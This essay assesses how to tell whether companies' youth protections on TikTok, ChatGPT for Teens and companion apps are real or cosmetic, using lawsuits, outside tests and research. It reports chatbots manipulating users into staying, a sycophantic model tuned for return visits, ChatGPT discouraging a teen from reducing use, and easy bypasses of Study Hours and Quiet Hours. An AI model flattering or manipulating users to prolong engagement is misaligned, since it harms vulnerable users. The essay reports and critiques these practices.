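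Kentucky also alleges that TikTok never meant the limit to reduce use by much. The company judged it by three measures, none of which was less screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent". An executive allegedly approved the feature on condition that it barely affected TikTok's core metrics, and the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

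A 10% fall would have cut use by about 11 minutes a day, less than a quarter of what a firm limit would have removed. If Kentucky's account is right, TikTok had decided in advance that the protection should reduce use only slightly. A company that put engagement first could gladly have adopted a limit that weak.

TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek disputed this account, saying that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He defended the company's safeguards and listed default screen-time limits among the features it had introduced voluntarily. As quoted in both news reports, he gave no other figure for the limit's effect.

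Some caution is reasonable, because the public has seen only the passages that lawyers suing TikTok selected. An average can also hide larger effects. If one teenager in ten had cut back by 15 minutes and the rest had changed nothing, the average would have fallen by the same 1.5 minutes. TikTok had also announced the feature as a way to help teenagers manage their time, which is not quite a promise that they would watch less. The small drop is therefore weaker evidence against the company than the alleged measures of success, which would show what it wanted from the feature.

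The European Commission has since criticised the same tools. In February 2026, it described TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss and said that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission had examined internal data as well as the public product. Its findings are preliminary, and TikTok rejects them (Computer Weekly, *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*). By November, the Commission had issued another preliminary finding, about harmful "rabbit holes" in TikTok's personalised feed. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that regulators should demand changes to the basic design of such products instead of accepting minor adjustments.

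### Labels and selected scores

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter rules that apply when a user reports being under 18 or the company's software predicts it. The name works as a label that OpenAI gave its own product. The company also published evaluations of how the chatbot handles subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. But the RAND researcher points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out the share of actual teenagers that its system identifies. A chatbot could pass every published test without protecting a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult.

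A company can easily make its test scores look good by running twenty tests and publishing the five that went well. The published scores still show that the company tested something, and they give other people a result to reproduce. They would be much more informative if an outsider chose the tests beforehand and published every result. A label likewise means more when someone other than the company awards it and can take it away.

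Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, assessed ChatGPT for Teens from outside OpenAI. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that at the launch Robbie Torney, the group's head of AI assessments, said OpenAI had made important commitments but families needed evidence that they worked. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group gave the product that rating in October after finding failures in five key areas. OpenAI could not choose the rating, but a judge should still check how the group rates rival chatbots, because a reviewer who fails every product doesn't help parents choose between them.

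### What greenwashing research adds

Greenwashing means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Researchers who study it have described several kinds of symbolic action, and the allegations against TikTok contain an example of each.

A company can easily mislead through selective disclosure, publishing true but flattering figures and withholding the rest. According to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok staff called some of the company's published moderation figures "largely misleading" because they left out the harmful content that TikTok had missed. Suppose moderators find 50 of 100 harmful videos and remove 49 of them within a day. The company can truthfully report that it removes 98% of the harmful videos it finds within a day, even though the 50 it missed stay up. An evaluator can catch this by checking whether the percentage covers all harmful videos or only those the company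 found.

A company may also adopt a policy and not carry it out. TikTok doesn't let children under 13 open a standard account, but Allyn and colleagues report that it told moderators not to act on reports of underage users unless the account itself identified the user as under 13. To check whether a policy is carried out, an evaluator can ask who enforces it, how many staff they have and how often they acted last year.

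The time limit is a less obvious case, because TikTok did carry out its policy. A journalist who opened a teenager's account could have confirmed that the limit was on, but that check would not have revealed how little it changed. To catch the same fault in a chatbot's protection, a judge would need the results of a holdout test.

### What cheap signals are still good for

A judge can learn more from the absence of an easily faked signal than from its presence. Suppose 95% of committed companies and 80% of engagement-first companies have a page on healthy use, and a judge starts with a 30% estimate that a company is committed. Finding the page raises that estimate only to 34%. Finding no page lowers it to about 10%, because committed companies rarely leave it out. These rates are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any signal that nearly every sincere company sends.

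A specific promise is also more useful than a vague one, even when both are equally easy to make. OpenAI said in August that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Anyone with a test account can look for breaches of those rules. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some guardrails were not working as promised, and the criticism had force because OpenAI had said what the guardrails would do. Likewise, the states could compare TikTok's public statements with its internal documents, and they now argue that the company deceived the public about the risks.

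How firmly such a promise binds a company depends on how much it would lose by breaking it, in customers or sometimes in court. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, complained that ChatGPT for Teens came with "no accountability mechanism". Companies may also respond to this kind of scrutiny by promising less, so anyone who criticises broken promises should be at least as hard on a company that avoids making promises people could check.

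## Checking protections that are on by default

A company usually gives up more when it turns an optional tool into the default, meaning the setting a user has without choosing anything.

Suppose 5% of users turn on an optional limit that cuts their time by 20%. Total time falls by 1%. If the company turns on a limit for everyone that cuts time by only 10%, and 80% of users keep it, total time falls by 8%. The default limit is half as strict but reduces total use eight times as much, so a company that puts engagement first has much more reason to avoid it.

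This arithmetic is based on equal use by both groups, but people who keep the limit probably use the chatbot less than people who turn it off. If the 20% who turn it off account for half of all time spent on the chatbot, the default cuts total time by only 5% and misses the heaviest users.

### How strong defaults are

The 80% in that example is invented, but researchers have measured how much defaults change what people end up with. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering nearly 74,000 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had it unless they opted out. On average, the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. If 30% of users would turn on a protection themselves,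 a default of average strength would raise that to about 57%.

The 58 comparisons varied widely. Of these, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect and two found the reverse. The true average may also be smaller than the published one, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a different correction to a later collection of experiments. The average effect of changes to the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the analysis used only the most precise result from each study. The paper called the evidence for that group undecided.

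Neither collection was about chatbots, so a judge should ask what share of users still have a protection on after three months rather than assume that nearly all do. The company's wording also matters, because Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people see them as a recommendation or as the normal state of things. A banner reading "Your experience is currently limited" would undermine both impressions.

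People also have to find and understand optional limits before they can use them. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' safety settings on social media, found that Instagram puts its screen-time controls under "Time Management" while YouTube uses labels such as "Time Watched". In *A Necessary Evil* (2026), most of the teenagers interviewed expected a screen-time setting to monitor them, and few expected it to make them stop.

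### Who is covered

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of rules and settings within ordinary ChatGPT for users known or thought to be under 18. Some of its protections are on by default, while others need a parent. The "Reduce sensitive content" filter is on from the start, and the teenager can't turn it off. Alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders require linked accounts. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes these alerts under the heading "Stronger protections, on by default", so a hurried parent could easily think they work without linked accounts.

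The most detailed outside test, and the basis for the "unacceptable risk" rating, is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before the launch on 18 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts on the same kinds of account in both periods to see what the launch had changed.

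When it launched the Institute in May, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. The testers therefore take money from a foundation connected with OpenAI, the company they were testing, and from Anthropic, one of its main rivals, which could bias them in either direction. Common Sense Media says the Institute has full editorial independence and bars funders' current employees from its advisory board. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct factual errors, but had no say over the rating.

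An evaluator can check a default protection by asking, in order, whom it covers, whether it activates, how easily a user can get past it, whether it holds in long conversations and whether it survives updates. The order matters because a protection that never reaches a teenager fails even if it works well for others.

Whether a user gets the teenage protections depends on OpenAI's age prediction, which uses signals such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. The testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds but wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning middle-school homework, puberty and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

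*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it deliberately relies on several signals, not just a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. OpenAI says that until then it gives the user some extra protection, though less than the teenage version provides. The seven-day test shows that a 13-year-old who lies about their age can spend at least a week without the full protections, and the testers saw no visible sign of the weaker ones. The test was too short to show whether the system would have identified these accounts later. Repeating it for three weeks would give better evidence.

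Even a modest error rate is serious when so many teenagers use ChatGPT. The Decoder puts the number of under-18s using it each week at about 100 million. If OpenAI had to estimate all their ages and still mistook 12% of them for adults, the rate given in press reports early in 2026, 12 million would get the adult version. The true number should be lower because many teenagers give their real age, and predictions may have improved since then. Teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in are another gap, which Torney and Radesky raised at the launch in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

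### Whether the protection activates

The testers' most alarming result was that no parental alerts arrived, although OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting any conversation. They then played four teenagers: one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted between a few minutes and an hour, and every one contained explicit disclosures.

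Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch each came within an hour of testing on the subject. The Youth AI Safety Institute inferred from this that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a teenager's messages are.

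OpenAI gave a different explanation. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. OpenAI also told Bonifacic that a technical issue may have caused a delay.

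The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but they stood by their findings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, they had also confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the new features were fully launched. But a feature can be launched nationally and still be inactive on an account linked an hour ago, so that confirmation doesn't answer OpenAI's point.

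The accounts linked for longer do count against OpenAI's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many there were. The Institute's own explanation is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories of sensitive conversations but had also been linked for a long time, so the results don't fully separate the two causes. A better test would be to link an account, use it only for homework for a week, and then make one explicit disclosure. If no alert followed, the activation period could not be the reason.

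Parents have cause for concern even if OpenAI is right. A parent who links accounts at bedtime after a worrying remark needs to know that alerts won't work until the early hours. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI's documentation warns that changes to parental controls may not take effect immediately. However, OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after receiving the Institute's draft. The eating-disorder alerts that OpenAI announced on 18 August did not start until 10 September.

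Broken alerts are weak evidence that a company puts engagement first, because they don't obviously increase use of the chatbot. Poor engineering is at least as likely an explanation. Announcing a protection before it works is more suspicious, because the company gains parents' trust immediately and only later, if ever, pays to make the protection work.

### How easily a user can get past it

Study Mode is meant to give students hints instead of answers, and parents can set Study Hours during which new chats start in that mode. The app puts "@study" in front of each message, and when the testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Quiet Hours, which shut the app down, were harder to get around, but changing the device's time zone worked.

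A separate homework reminder appears when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. It came up in 91% of the relevant tests, and ChatGPT then did the assignment in all 80 of them. Before the launch, ChatGPT had done the assignment about 80% of the time. As with TikTok's time limit, a journalist who checked only whether the reminder appeared would have concluded that it worked.

OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave, after consulting education experts and teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media replied, in an interview with Bonifacic, that a family would fire a private tutor who offered to do a student's homework. Both have a point, since a student who already understands the method may reasonably want to check an answer, but a parent who sets Study Hours probably expects more protection than a word that a child can delete.

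People who try to beat a protection learn what a determined teenager could do, but most teenagers may behave very differently. Small obstacles sometimes have large effects. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations for added inconvenience, though from only five results and with a wide margin of error. OpenAI could count how many students delete the prefix. Without that number, a judge should treat Study Hours as a protection that an engagement-first company could offer without losing many users, because students who want quick answers can still get them without going to a rival.

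### Whether it holds in long conversations

Common Sense Media warned in an earlier assessment that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations" with teenagers seeking companionship and mental health advice. A short test will miss this kind of failure. A judge can make the same request in the first message and again after 150 messages, then open a new chat to see whether the protection resets.

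Break reminders show why starting a new chat matters. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), OpenAI said that teenagers who spent extended time in ChatGPT would get more frequent reminders to step away. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, or roughly an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats.

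The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each question could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing one. OpenAI could presumably count time across chats, since it already runs Quiet Hours by the clock. If it did, the reminders would reach many more heavy users and be better evidence of welfare design.

ChatGPT also asked for feedback at bad moments. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the supposed teenager to rate the app. In another conversation, where the tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, it asked which of two responses the user preferred.

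### Whether it survives an update

Companies change their models often, and a protection that worked in July may be weaker in September. To test for this, the Institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

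| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A hotline, for suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 77% |
| A hotline, for depression prompts | 63% | 3% |
| A hotline, for substance-use prompts | 4% | 58% |

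ChatGPT for Teens thus missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, but the earlier version had already missed 23%. The difference is about six prompts out of 201, which could be chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the near-disappearance of hotlines from replies about depression.

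OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as the Institute acknowledges, so the new teenage settings may not be the cause. The Institute also did not measure how closely its scorers agreed. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be correct, because the number of hotlines shown to teenagers could rise if more of them wrote about crises, even if ChatGPT had become less likely to offer one in reply to any given message.

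Some protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for sexual or romantic roleplay, before and after the launch, and generally did not give methods of self-harm. It refused to give one supposed 13-year-old a minimum calorie count to restrict to, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The clinicians who reviewed the replies judged many of them sound, and some better than those from before the launch.

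ChatGPT's friendliness barely changed between the two versions. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, both versions answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August promise about emotional dependence.

Refusing sexual roleplay with children reveals little about a company's motives, because any large company would fear the scandal and the lawsuits. Making the chatbot less friendly would be stronger evidence, since one that talks like a friend probably brings some teenagers back. OpenAI's failure to do this is limited evidence that engagement weighed heavily, because changing a model's tone in every conversation is also much harder than training it to refuse a clearly defined request.

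### What the law already requires

A protection loses most of its value as a signal when the law requires it, so anyone judging a chatbot needs to know what the law already requires. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve US states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependency.

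New York then went further with a law that its governor signed on 28 October 2026. It adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the features companies may no longer provide to minors. A chatbot may not present itself as capable of human emotion, claim a personal relationship, flatter the user, offer opinions as its own, or draw on personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session. Companies can't simply accept a user's word that they are an adult, and penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

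Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of committed companies and 20% of engagement-first companies have a protection before such a law, and 98% and 95% have it afterwards. Before the law, a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is committed would raise that estimate to 56% on seeing the protection. Under the law, seeing it raises the estimate only to 31%, while finding it missing lowers the estimate to about 15%. A judge should therefore treat a legally required protection as a minimum. Children still benefit from the law, and probably more than they would from a few companies' voluntary efforts.

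When the Institute's testers used a teenage account to ask ChatGPT for its favourite colour, it answered, "Probably deep blue". From January, that reply to a known minor in New York may count as a personal opinion, although The Indian Express points out that the law doesn't define the term. Removing such replies in August, as OpenAI's own new rules seemed to promise, would have been better evidence of care than removing them in January, which would show only that the company obeys the law.

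Adopting a protection early is a signal only if the company does so well before the law requires it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens about four and a half months before 2027, when most of the state laws take effect. A company that launches a protection then, expecting it to be required in January, loses only four and a half months of the use that the protection prevents, and can advertise its foresight in the meantime. Lawsuits can create similar pressure before any statute does. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced its first parental controls while it and other chatbot companies faced legal claims over harm to young people.

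Protections for adults are usually more informative than those for minors because laws require less for adults. ChatGPT for Teens ends when OpenAI classifies the user as 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the user can then turn "Reduce sensitive content" back on, but this restores only some of the earlier protections. People can still be lonely after they turn 18. A company that also stopped its chatbot from acting like a friend to adults, unless they asked for it, would give up some usage even though few laws require it to.

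Someone judging a chatbot can also check whether it has the same protections in places without such laws. If a company applies New York's rules in Ohio, it may be choosing to do more than the law requires, or it may just find one version cheaper to run than several. The laws also cover different products, so the same protection on the same chatbot can be required in one state and voluntary in another. Colorado's law covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only products that act human and sustain a relationship.

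### The case against strict defaults

Many adults don't want a company to decide how long they should talk to a chatbot or what they may discuss. Age prediction adds to this complaint because it sometimes treats adults as children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teenage version and considered having to prove their age an invasion of privacy. To leave that version, they have to verify their age through an outside company, Persona.

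Even an accurate system would wrongly restrict many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.1 billion adult users and 100 million minors, and the system identifies 88% of the minors but wrongly flags 2% of the adults. It would restrict 88 million minors and 22 million adults, so one in five people in the teenage version would be there by mistake. OpenAI could restrict fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but it would then miss more minors.

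Where a company sets that threshold can itself be a signal. Wrongly restricted adults may leave for a rival, so a company that accepts more of these mistakes to find more children risks losing users. Vaishnavi J reports that in September 2025 OpenAI committed to using its under-18 protections when it was uncertain about a user's age. A week of partial protection for a user who says they are 13 fits that commitment poorly, unless the company has good evidence that adults often claim to be children.

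Adults should be able to turn default protections off easily, which answers the charge of paternalism. Some will think about break reminders and decide against them, and one click should be enough to turn them off, without an identity check. Anyone judging a company should therefore mark it down if children can easily turn off a protection, and also if adults can't. Companies could also ask every adult at sign-up whether they want reminders, which would leave the choice with the user and probably reach more people than a setting buried in a menu.

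Alerting parents can also work against a teenager's interests. One of the Institute's invented characters, a suicidal 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father, and she warned in one message that he would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to him could put her in danger. OpenAI may have made alerts rare partly for reasons like this. If ChatGPT notified parents of every dark remark, some teenagers would stop confiding at all. The Institute wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take. That would help outsiders tell whether OpenAI is being cautious or neglectful, though a very detailed list of triggers would also show teenagers how to avoid them.

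## Measuring what a protection costs in time spent and revenue

When TikTok set a 60-minute limit for teenagers, their average use fell by only 1.4%, so the company gave up very little. To recognise a protection that requires a company to give up more, a judge needs to know which parts of a chatbot keep people using it and what the company would lose by removing them. Experiments on companion apps and reporting from inside OpenAI both show that companies would lose something.

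### What companion apps gain when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users hold ongoing conversations with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

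The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. On each app, they had GPT-4o play a user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two coders checked the apps' replies to the goodbyes for six manipulative tactics, such as guilt about leaving early, hints of something worth staying for, and role-played physical restraint.

Five of the apps used at least one of these tactics in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish never used any of them. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their view that a company's intentions shape its app's behaviour, since Flourish focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company legally set up to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. But Flourish was also the only one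 of the six that sold no paid extras, so it had less to gain from longer chats. Advertising doesn't explain the differences between the other five, since Chai showed ads and had the lowest rate, while Replika showed none and used the tactics more than twice as often.

The researchers tested the tactics' effects in experiments whose analysis plans they had registered in advance. (The abstract mentions four experiments, but the main text describes three, with about 3,450 American adults in total.) In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it from 0 to 100.

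| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading with the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

In the paper's headline result, manipulative replies raised engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times, but the largest gain in time was 82 seconds. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic works without a long relationship.

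People stayed because the hint made them curious or because they were angry and kept writing, often to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

These results help a judge decide which changes require a company to give something up. Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, so a company that puts engagement first might well remove them out of self-interest. The hint kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. Removing it would sacrifice use with no obvious commercial return, so it is better evidence of welfare design. However, people stated these intentions after reading a single exchange, so the experiments can't show whether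 months of such hints would eventually drive users away from a real app.

Giving up the hints may still sacrifice little total chat time. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and each hint adds 82 seconds, hints lengthen the average conversation by about ten seconds, or 1% of a 15-minute chat. In very long conversations, where half of users say goodbye, the average gain is about 41 seconds. These estimates are rough because they combine farewell rates from one set of apps with an experiment on another, but they suggest that most of the gain comes from the heaviest users.

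### Warmth and return visits at OpenAI

A model's general manner affects every reply, so changing it could cost a company much more than changing one line at the end of a reply. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

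In April 2025, OpenAI compared several possible updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, by testing them on some of its users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH's replies flattered users and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

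Users complained about the new model immediately, and by that Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The company concluded that it had trained the model with too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It went back to its March version, which Sam Altman also described as too sycophantic.

HH shows that a manner OpenAI's own staff distrusted could raise retention, so a company that refuses such a model may give up some use, though the account doesn't say how much. Withdrawing HH was weak evidence of care, because the flattery had by then become a public embarrassment and keeping it might have hurt OpenAI more than removing it. Rejecting HH before release, when only the tone team objected and the test results favoured it, would have been much stronger evidence, although outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

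In August, OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

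Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She gave the same reason for tracking return visits as OpenAI's August statement. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Turley's message doesn't prove that GPT-5 reduced use, since a product can disappoint its managers while still growing. We also can't tell from the target of 5% more users whether OpenAI planned to reach it through better search, faster answers, more warmth or some other change.

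In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again for people who wanted that. The public evidence fits two explanations. OpenAI may have given up some warmth for safety, found that this reduced time spent or revenue, and restored some of the warmth. Or GPT-5 may have fixed the worst failures, making a friendlier tone safe enough to offer as a choice.

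### How to measure the sacrifice

OpenAI could have estimated how much the safer model reduced time spent and revenue with a holdout test, by withholding the model from a random group of users. Comparing use before and after a launch is much less reliable, because school holidays, a rival's new model or a marketing campaign can change use by more than the protection does.

A company that runs such a test should count everyone in the group it first assigned them to, including people who turn the protection off or stop using the chatbot. If a strict limit drives away the heaviest users and the company counts only those who remain, it will mistake their departure for a fall in each person's use and overlook the lost customers.

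The comparison needs to cover at least three outcomes: total minutes of use, retention, and paid conversion (the share of free users who start paying). These can move in opposite directions. For example, a user who stops staying up until two in the morning may spend fewer minutes with the chatbot but be more willing to renew.

The groups also have to be large, because people differ so much in how long they use a chatbot. Suppose that daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a measure of how widely people vary around the average. With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference in average use is

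40 × √(2/n)

With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference in average daily use is 0.57 minutes, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 minutes either way. A protection that cut use by a minute a day could easily go undetected. With a million users in each group, the margin falls to about 0.11 minutes, and the same effect would be easy to detect. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run the larger test, so it has little excuse for reporting that a small one found no significant change.

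A short test can overstate or understate a protection's effect on use and revenue. In the first week, people may notice a reminder and obey it because it is new. Over several months, a protection may weaken a habit, so that use falls further than it did at first. Yearly subscribers won't show whether they are dissatisfied until their renewal comes up. Six months is probably a reasonable minimum for an app with monthly plans, though it would still miss many yearly renewals.

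If a company limits text chat, some users will switch to its voice chat or video feed, and the company will keep much of their time. A test therefore has to count use of all the company's products. A judge should be suspicious of a company that reports a fall in use only for the feature it restricted.

### An example in dollars

All the figures in this example are invented. A company runs a companion app with 10 million users and earns money from advertising and a $10 monthly subscription. It is considering whether to stop the companions from hinting that they have more to say when users leave. For six months, it removes the hints for a random million users and keeps them for another million.

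| Average per user per month | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of text chat | 250 | 232 |
| Minutes of voice chat | 50 | 56 |
| Total minutes | 300 | 288 |
| Share who pay | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Advertising income, at $2 per 1,000 minutes | $0.600 | $0.576 |
| Subscription income | $0.500 | $0.490 |
| Computing cost, at $0.50 per 1,000 minutes | $0.150 | $0.144 |
| Income left after computing | $0.950 | $0.922 |

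Removing the hints costs the company 2.8 cents per user per month. For 10 million users, that is $3.36 million a year, or about 2.5% of the app's $132 million revenue. If the company had counted only text chat, it would have estimated a loss of 18 minutes instead of 12, and a cost of $4.44 million, because it would have missed the six minutes that users moved to voice chat.

Whether the change is a costly signal also depends on how much the resulting trust is worth to the company. If approval from parents and reviewers is worth $2 million a year, removing the hints would still lose the company $1.36 million. An engagement-first company would therefore keep them, while a committed company would remove them if it valued the benefit to users at more than that amount. If approval is worth $5 million, both companies would remove the hints, so observers could not infer their motives from the change.

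A company can fake a sacrifice. It could add hints in January, remove them in June and announce that it had given up 4% of the time users spent on its product. Or it could remove the hints and recover the lost time by sending more notifications. Anyone judging the claim should ask how the product worked a year earlier and what else the company changed at the same time. The best evidence is a long test in which one group of users keeps the old product while another gets all the changes together.

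### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited these users to two hours a day until the ban took effect in late November. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025).

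Character.AI's ban was a large sacrifice by industry standards. TIME reports that the company had more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on it. If one in ten of them was a minor with average habits, the ban put about 750,000 hours of use a day at risk. The figure could be higher, since the company describes young people as its core audience, or lower if many minors passed as adults. Teenagers may bring in less money than adults, so the company probably lost a smaller share of its revenue than of its usage time.

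Minors may also have spent some of that time on the app's other features, which they could still use, including a feed of short AI-generated videos that they can personalise. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TIME that he was betting on building more compelling experiences and accepted that some users would leave. Anyone judging the ban would need to know how much time teenagers spent on the whole app afterwards.

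Lawsuits are another possible explanation for the ban. Families had accused the company of serious harm to children, and one mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with a character, died by suicide. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that the timing suggested a pragmatic motive. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had settled several of these cases and that its changes might protect it from further legal action. A company indifferent to users' welfare would have made the same decision if it expected to lose more in court than it earned from teenagers.

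Anand denied that the lawsuits determined the timing. He cited new research on the risks of long-term chatbot use, including work on sycophancy by OpenAI and Anthropic. But the company had mentioned questions from regulators and advice from experts and parents in its announcement, so outside pressure was at least part of the background.

He also supported a bill to ban AI companions for minors throughout the United States. A company committed to users' welfare would want such a ban because teenagers might otherwise move to a less careful rival. A company that put engagement first would also want the ban if it had already lost its teenage users and wanted its competitors to lose theirs. His support is therefore weak evidence about motive, although the bill might still protect children.

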